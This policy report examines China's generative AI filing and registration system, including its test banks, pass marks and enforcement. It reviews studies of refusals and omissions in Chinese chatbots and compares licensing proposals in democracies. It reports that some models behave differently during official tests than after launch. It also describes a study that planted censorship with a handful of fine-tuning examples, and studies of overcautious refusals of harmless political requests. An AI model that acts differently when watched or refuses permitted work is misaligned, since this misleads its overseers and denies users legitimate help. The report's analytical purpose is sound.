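Many products can avoid most of this. If a travel company builds a trip planner that directly calls a model another firm has already filed, the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) only registers the application, according to the agency's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Sabio places the dividing line at the model's weights. A company that only writes prompts for a filed model can often register, while one that fine-tunes the model, or runs an open-source model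 independently, will probably need a full filing. An application that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot just register, so app makers have a strong reason to build on models the CAC has already accepted.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank may let its staff use an unfiled model to summarize documents, but it would probably need a filing before adding the same model to its customer app. The measures also require no approval for training. Their main control therefore applies when a model is offered to the public, after the stages at which Salvador and Belfield wanted regulators to look for dangerous capabilities.

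### What the technical standard covers

Companies base the self-assessment on a technical standard. A national committee on cybersecurity standards issued the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated both, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. But according to its introduction, the 2025 version supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have a hard time getting a filing number. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft that version, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

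Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. The table gives the minimum number of keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | "Must refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
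| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical or financial content | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

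The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates, but it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, so a company could leave out privacy and copyright. Some risks in the first group, such as terrorism and pornography, would appear on content lists in most countries. Others protect the government from criticism, or could easily be used to do so, and "harming the national image" is the clearest example. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the May 2024 draft, concluded that "political censorship is the bottom line for this standard".

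A model that refused all political questions would fail the standard. The company prepares a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. If a user asks how the National People's Congress works, for example, the model should probably answer, and the answer should contain none of the 31 risks. The standard therefore affects what a model says about China as well as what it refuses to discuss.

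The 2024 document also told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this passage, and its list of 31 risks does not name these abilities, though "endangering national security" might cover some of them. A developer can meet every published pass mark without running the dangerous-capability tests that supporters of frontier licensing have in mind.

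Another dropped clause had required anyone building a service on another firm's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models. Others thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned a foreign model enough.

### Pass marks and a scoring example

The 2025 standard sets these pass marks:

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
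|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
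| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The percentages are the same as in 2024, although the older document required separate software checks of the answers by keyword and by a classification model. The main text of the 2025 standard includes only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent mark for answers. The other percentages are in an appendix of reference methods. The developer runs all these tests itself or hires an agency, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired one. If a company prepared its report in-house, the 2024 document required its legal representative and the managers in charge of safety and legal review to sign it, so a false report would carry their signatures.

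Suppose the Guangzhou company's reviewers read 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 68 of them, which leaves 93.2 percent acceptable. The software flags 85 of another 1,000 answers, for a score of 91.5 percent. The model passes both tests. It also refuses 287 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 95.7 percent, which is two more than required. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6 percent, and the limit is 15 questions. The model's output does not comply because the standard requires a pass on every item.

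After the engineers loosen the filter, the model wrongly refuses only 14 questions, but its correct refusals fall to 284, one short of the pass mark. The company has to teach the model to distinguish questions it should answer from those it should refuse, for example a question about the history of Tibet from one that argues for its independence. Making the model refuse more or fewer questions overall will not solve the problem.

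A model can pass these tests while failing every question on a single subject, so a government that tolerates no arguments for separatism cannot rely on the total scores. In a "must refuse" bank of the smallest permitted size, separatism might account for only 20 of the 500 questions, and a random draw of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96 percent and pass. In the general test, if 50 of the 2,000 questions were on separatism, failing all of them would lower a model's score by about 2.5 percentage points.

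That may be partly why officials test the models themselves and often ask for more than the standard does. According to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, provincial offices frequently want higher scores. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. On a 300-question test, that means 291 refusals, so the company in the example would have passed the published test with 287 but fallen short of NetEase's recommendation. The appendix helps applicants prepare, but officials can still find their preparation insufficient.

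### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the system in nearly opposite ways. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that lawyers saw many AI firms "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than to obtain a license before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote that regulators had in practice begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding official acceptance until they felt satisfied with a model's safety and security.

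The wording of the law supports Zhang. Article 17 refers to filing, and the CAC had removed the draft's requirement for an assessment before launch. Article 23 of the same measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit, which suggests that the filing is not itself a permit. The original algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, also promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce its cost to companies.

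Sheehan's view rests on how officials handle public chatbots. They get access to a chatbot before launch, ask for changes, and issue the number only when they are satisfied. Bit Wise concluded from the interviews that regulators can block a product from going online. An estimate from the same period, published by the news outlet 36Kr in May 2024, is less helpful. It found that only about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public.

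Sheehan's description is more accurate for public chatbots that run on the company's own model, because the company cannot lawfully launch them without an official's consent. Zhang's description fits the statute and the registration of applications built on filed models, which now make up a large part of the system. The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers stressed that procedures kept changing, but later evidence does not suggest that the CAC has stopped testing models before accepting them.

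Whether the process is called a filing or a license matters partly because of China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004. Under that law, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a license application and can extend this by 10. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. The law bars central government departments from creating new licenses through their own rules, a power it reserves mostly for legislatures and the State Council, China's cabinet. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which the CAC issued with six other departments. If a filing counted as a license, the CAC would have to meet the deadlines and might need a firmer legal basis for the system.

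Companies keep some protections under the filing procedure. Article 17 refers them to the 2022 rules, which, in DigiChina's translation, contain a 30-day limit and a duty to give reasons. But both concern whether the papers are complete. An office that wants another round of testing can presumably treat the file as incomplete, so the 30 days never begin. It also has no refusal to explain, since it has only asked for improvements. The filing label therefore seems to spare the CAC the licensing law's deadlines and its requirement to give reasons for refusals. The CAC may have chosen the label for another reason, because Chinese agencies were using *beian* for websites and many other things long before chatbots. A court might disregard the label if a developer sued, but a developer that will soon need the same officials to accept its next model has little reason to sue.

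### Growth in filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals of successful applications. The figures in the table come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC's notice of November 20, 2026.

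| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| June 30, 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | More than 700 | No figure |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

From July to October 2026 the authorities accepted 257 filings, about two a day, and 357 registrations. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. The total is now more than six times as high, so the agency has evidently managed to process more of them, perhaps because it has added staff, tests less or receives better-prepared files.

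The growth shows that approval is common and that the system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching many products, but it is a poor guide to how much officials demand in return. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The list does not distinguish a chatbot that needed six rounds of changes from one that officials accepted at once, and it omits companies that gave up.

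### Enforcement and app stores

A company that skips the procedure risks a warning, an order to correct the fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspension of the service. Fines under the 2022 rules are at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), which is little for a large developer. Losing access to users does much more damage, and app store operators can cut off that access quickly.

They began to do so before the Interim Measures took effect. On July 31, 2023, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

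In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. Its first targets included failure to file or register a model, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, removed more than 6 million pieces of information and dealt with over 26,000 accounts. These figures cover all the offenses together, so it is unclear how many products were targeted for failing to file or register. Huawei had also added a special check of filings and labels to its app store, according to the same report. People's Daily Online's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes a second phase aimed at false information, violent or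 vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, which concerns how people use AI more than whether a model has a filing.

### Models that run on phones

Until 2026 the published filings did not include models made specifically for smartphones. On July 15 the CAC announced the first seven, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called the decision "regulatory approval", an understandable description since the phone makers had been waiting for it. Apple had introduced its AI features in the United States in October 2024, though the regulator may be responsible for only part of the delay in China. The filing covered only phones, so Apple later had to add tablets and laptops. It had done so by November 9, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

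A model on a phone can answer without contacting the company's servers, where the filters normally run. The 2025 standard therefore moves some of the controls onto the device. Users must activate the service through an official channel. The phone also needs a security module that checks the model's answers, using tools such as a keyword library, and keeps safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The company must update the keywords regularly when the phone is online, so it can change the list used to filter offline answers even after the phone is sold.

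## Has China's filing system changed what chatbots say?

Chinese chatbots refuse political questions, dodge them or recite official positions more often than American ones do, and the filing tests are probably part of the reason. The most direct evidence comes from people who have been through the tests. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had run its audit in the company's conference room. The model failed for reasons that weren't very clear, so the staff asked people at other companies what to change. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the newspaper at length.

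### What officials test

The Financial Times reported that officials put batches of questions to each model, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI all had to take part. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported the same month that companies prepared 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model had to decline, about half of them political. Both figures are at least ten times the published minimums.

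In December 2025, the Journal's *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that Beijing had formalized its rules on data filtering and ideological testing in November. A summary of the report, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, adds that specialized agencies have formed to help companies pass the test.

Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, which retells the Financial Times report, cites a Shanghai developer who said that models have to answer during the tests, where refusals are limited, but that nobody pays attention once they are live. Some companies then block every question about Xi to avoid trouble. Moonshot's chatbot Kimi rejected most questions about him. The public may therefore get a more censored chatbot than the one officials approved, and outside researchers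 usually test the public version.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

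When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Two further checks make it unlikely that the gap arose simply because the Chinese models were weaker or trained on different text. On 30 less sensitive questions about China, the gap between the two groups was much smaller. Asking in English instead of Chinese lowered refusals, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models.

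Some of the refused questions had little to do with politics. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect the reason was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Omissions

Omitting the important part of an answer is harder to notice than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing. Omissions are also harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a full answer would contain.

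Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. The Chinese models Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Censorship might explain that answer, but models also invent biographies when their training data contains little about a person.

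*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analyzed descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models. It counted an omission whenever a model left out an accusation or a credit that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused requests about people born in China more often than requests about others. Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look fairly open. But the evidence on omissions is thin. Only nine of the 57 China-born figures had an accusation or credit concerning crimes that met the 80 percent threshold, most of the models were Western, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally short.

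DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two texts. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. Twelve requests (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases (11.1 percent), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with any of the 20 control topics unrelated to China.

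The 1.9 percent is not directly comparable to the 36 percent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because the studies counted different things. Pan and Xu counted short apologies as refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, so an apology that followed on-topic reasoning would fall among the 72. A request to comment on a social issue is also milder than a question about a dissident.

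Qiu and colleagues then fed R1's reasoning into DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, to generate the answer they would have expected, and compared its wording with that of R1's real answer. For 52 topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not the real one. On broader themes, the real answers made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", which are common words in the party newspaper People's Daily. This comparison is less convincing than the keyword count, because the missing words also included "dimension" and "objective", which look like traces of a model planning its answer, and because plenty of writing that is not propaganda mentions innovation.

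### Official positions

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship comes with the downloadable weights and does not depend on DeepSeek's servers. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 answered 97.3 percent of these prompts with a stock statement favorable to China and openly refused the other 2.7 percent. When asked about the background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and answered that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

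These prompts can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the ones it had censored. In a second test, which is more useful for measuring this, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4 percent of the 10,030 prompts, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored 0.3 percent or less. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the prompts based on how R1 responded to them. Still, DeepSeek released all these models under the same rules and they behave very differently, so the rules alone do not determine how much censorship is trained into the weights.

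Woo similarly reported in the Journal that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers concluded that companies add much of it after training. It seems that some companies rely mainly on filters around the model, while at least one, R1's developer, also trained the approved answers into it.

A model can be trained to censor with few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. A small model trained on the mixture then censored 191 of 200 new Taiwan prompts and did about as well as before in mathematics and science. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects that the 30 examples had not covered. A company that fails the CAC's questions on one subject could therefore correct its model quickly, but the model might also start censoring subjects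 that no one had asked it to.

Chinese chatbots also give official positions to users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were prompted in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. The chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word on the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leadership.

### The same request in different countries

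Chinese and American models differ in many ways besides the government that regulates them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate political censorship from general caution.

The researchers first compared political requests with equally severe nonpolitical ones. If Chinese models are merely more cautious, they should refuse more of both. Suppose they refuse 80 percent of the political requests and 70 percent of the others, while American models refuse 50 and 60 percent. The gap between the Chinese and American models is then 30 points for political requests and 10 points for the others, so it is 20 points wider for politics. In the actual test, with four Chinese and four American models, it was 18.4 points wider.

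The test used 58 matched pairs of requests, but the researchers matched the two sets on overall severity rather than looking for a close counterpart to each request.

With only eight models, one or two unusual ones could produce the 18.4-point difference by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a randomization test, recalculating the difference for each of the 70 ways to label four models "Chinese" and the other four "American". About 17 of the 70 gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value was 0.243, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference became minus 0.9 points. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the two groups differ.

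It was also a poor test of censorship because the political requests asked for help with things like rigging elections, staging coups and persecuting ethnic groups, which developers in any country might want a model to refuse.

The second experiment is much more informative. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

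| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user toward official channels when the cities were Chinese. The model and the request were the same, so neither general caution nor a difference in what the user wanted can explain the gap.

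The Chinese models also refused 59.7 percent of requests to organize people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7 percent of the requests to organize even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

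When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between China and the foreign country shrank from about 62 points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more, for instance by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, and an audit that counts only refusals would miss them.

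### Causes other than filing

Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. That would be hard to prove, because their table shows that American models, which never went through a Chinese filing, also refused more often when a request concerned China.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found the same tendency for other countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). For the study, researchers in Australia asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticizing governments and their leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries.

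The averages hide large differences. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. The board said it could not determine the cause. Some refusals cited local laws, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable evidence.

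The American figures can serve as a rough baseline. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by about 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. The difference of about 39 points would then reflect everything particular to Chinese developers, of which the filing system is only one part.

Training data can also affect what chatbots say. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Chinese state media affects models that the CAC does not regulate. They searched a public collection of web text used for training and found that 1.64 percent of its Chinese documents overlapped heavily with articles that the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions,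 the share was almost 24 percent.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Commercial American models show a similar tilt. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers in two languages without knowing which was which. When the question was about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time.

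State media in its training data can therefore lead a model to repeat official positions even if no official tests it, but this explains refusals less well. OpenAI's models had evidently absorbed some of the same state media, since they could complete distinctive phrases from it, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Ordinary web text is also unlikely to have taught R1 to skip its reasoning and give a stock statement. Nor is training data entirely separate from filing, because companies must screen it for forbidden content before they apply.

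General censorship law would restrict chatbots even if the CAC abolished the tests. Its content bans apply for as long as a public chatbot operates, and officials enforce them after launch. Pan and Xu quote the authorities' account of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, which led Baichuan to stop using questionable data sources. It also led the technology company 360 and another firm to improve their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. The account does not link these changes to a filing.

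Companies' own caution is the hardest cause to separate. A forbidden answer can hurt a company far more than an unnecessary refusal, so it has reason to block too much. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in the Chinese models, which refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly recognized 95 percent of them as harmless in that respect. This caution is an effect of filing if a company fears failing the CAC's test, but an effect of general censorship law if it fears punishment after launch, as the companies that blocked questions about Xi apparently did.

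Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused 10 percent of the questions, while the Chinese models released later refused 32 to 60 percent. The American models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the new rules having increased censorship, but it rests on a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. The Measures also introduced content duties along with the filing requirement, so even a clear jump in August 2023 would not show which of them mattered. Some of the censorship predates the Measures, since 10 percent was already well above the rate for any American model, but the CAC had published its draft in April and developers could have prepared for it.

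### Evidence that would isolate the effect

The best study would compare the version of a model that a company first submits with the version that the CAC accepts. Researchers would ask both versions the same questions many times, with the same settings and filters, and record refusals, omissions and official wording separately. Any difference would come from changes made during testing. This would still miss whatever the company had removed before it applied. A version from before the company began its self-assessment would help show those removals, but ordinary improvements to the model would then also affect the result. Only the companies have these versions, and none of the studies used them.

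The closest public substitute is a comparison of successive releases. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* describes how the SpeechMap project asked several Chinese models 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China, in English, Chinese and Finnish. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 was more evasive than the original. But the update also changed much else about the model, and no public record shows whether officials asked for any of the changes.

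Researchers could also compare a filed service in China with an unfiled copy of the same weights running abroad. This would show what the company adds to the model for the Chinese public, but general censorship law would require some of those additions even without filing. The comparison would also understate the effect of filing if the company had already trained the approved answers into the weights, as DeepSeek may have done with R1. Researchers could get a closer match by using a version of the same model that the company offers only to businesses inside China. That version may not need to be filed but is still subject to China's cybersecurity law, although a company may worry less about what a few employees read than about what millions of people do.

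The filing standard's limit on refusals offers another way to detect the effect. General censorship law punishes forbidden answers but gives a company no reason to avoid refusals. The filing standard also fails a model that refuses too many permitted questions, including ones about China's political system. If the tests shape what models say, refusals on these subjects should give way to approved answers as a company gets closer to its filing number. R1's recitation of official positions fits this prediction, but the 36 percent refusal rate that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek fits it less well. Putting the same questions to the version of a model from each round of testing would show whether the shift happens.

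## Which approval and registration rules have democracies proposed or passed?

No large democracy has a law that makes developers of general-purpose AI models wait for official approval before release. Lawmakers have proposed such laws since 2023, but the AI laws they have passed mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report accidents or register. India came closest to the Chinese approach for two weeks in 2024, after a chatbot gave an unwelcome answer about the prime minister.

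### Licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman did not say exactly when a developer would need a license. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes OpenAI's support for licensing as typical of 2023, when safety was on many policymakers' minds.

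Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a fuller design. A regulator would need safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. The strongest enforcement option they discussed was requiring a license to deploy a frontier model, and possibly another to develop one. The test would be a risk assessment before release, with outside experts checking the developer's work.

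The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. It would require developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to run programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions concern a company's procedures, and the framework did not say how dangerous a model would have to be for the body to refuse a license.

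Later designs, such as Salvador's, which included agreed experiments, were more specific about the test. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed that an oversight body decide how widely a developer could share a model. The body might license a low-risk model for open-weight release but limit a riskier one to vetted customers. On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced a related bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

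Only a notification rule took effect in these years. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models using more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Tests without a pass mark

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dropped the license they had proposed earlier. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control, then recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

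The bill set no standard that a model had to meet, so officials could not reject a model for performing badly. They could delay a launch by requesting more material, because a developer could not lawfully deploy a model until it had supplied what they requested. The bill still required far more than the industry had offered. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods before release, but had not endorsed this bill. Disclosing testing methods does not require a company to hand over its model's weights.

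OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) also proposed compulsory tests without a pass mark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the government has since renamed, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. The blueprint opposed relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper", a description that fits the agency Altman had asked for three years earlier.

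The deadline addresses delay more directly than most proposals do, since officials gain nothing by holding up a review if the model is released anyway. But the same clause weakens the safety check. A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. An administration that wanted no evaluations could leave the office understaffed.

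The plan would still leave the government some leverage. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a company with large government contracts would have a strong reason to satisfy the evaluators.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act began circulating in the House. According to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it combined duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws about the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue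 a report before deploying each new frontier model, tell CAISI about accidents and submit to audits.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the draft would have CAISI's director license auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and require large developers to hire them. The summaries mention no power to hold back a model. Most of the argument over the draft was about state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called the new version of the moratorium a "non-starter".

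Part of the draft became a separate bill on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a product of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties as companies grow. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. Only very large developers must hire a licensed verification organization, which reports on them at least every six months.

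Large developers would also need a current statement on file, giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. The requirement is ordinary registration, despite wording that resembles a license, because the section gives officials no ground for refusing a complete statement.

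A different part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A model's opinion of the president is not covered. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster itself to be years away, though a court might well insist on more urgency.

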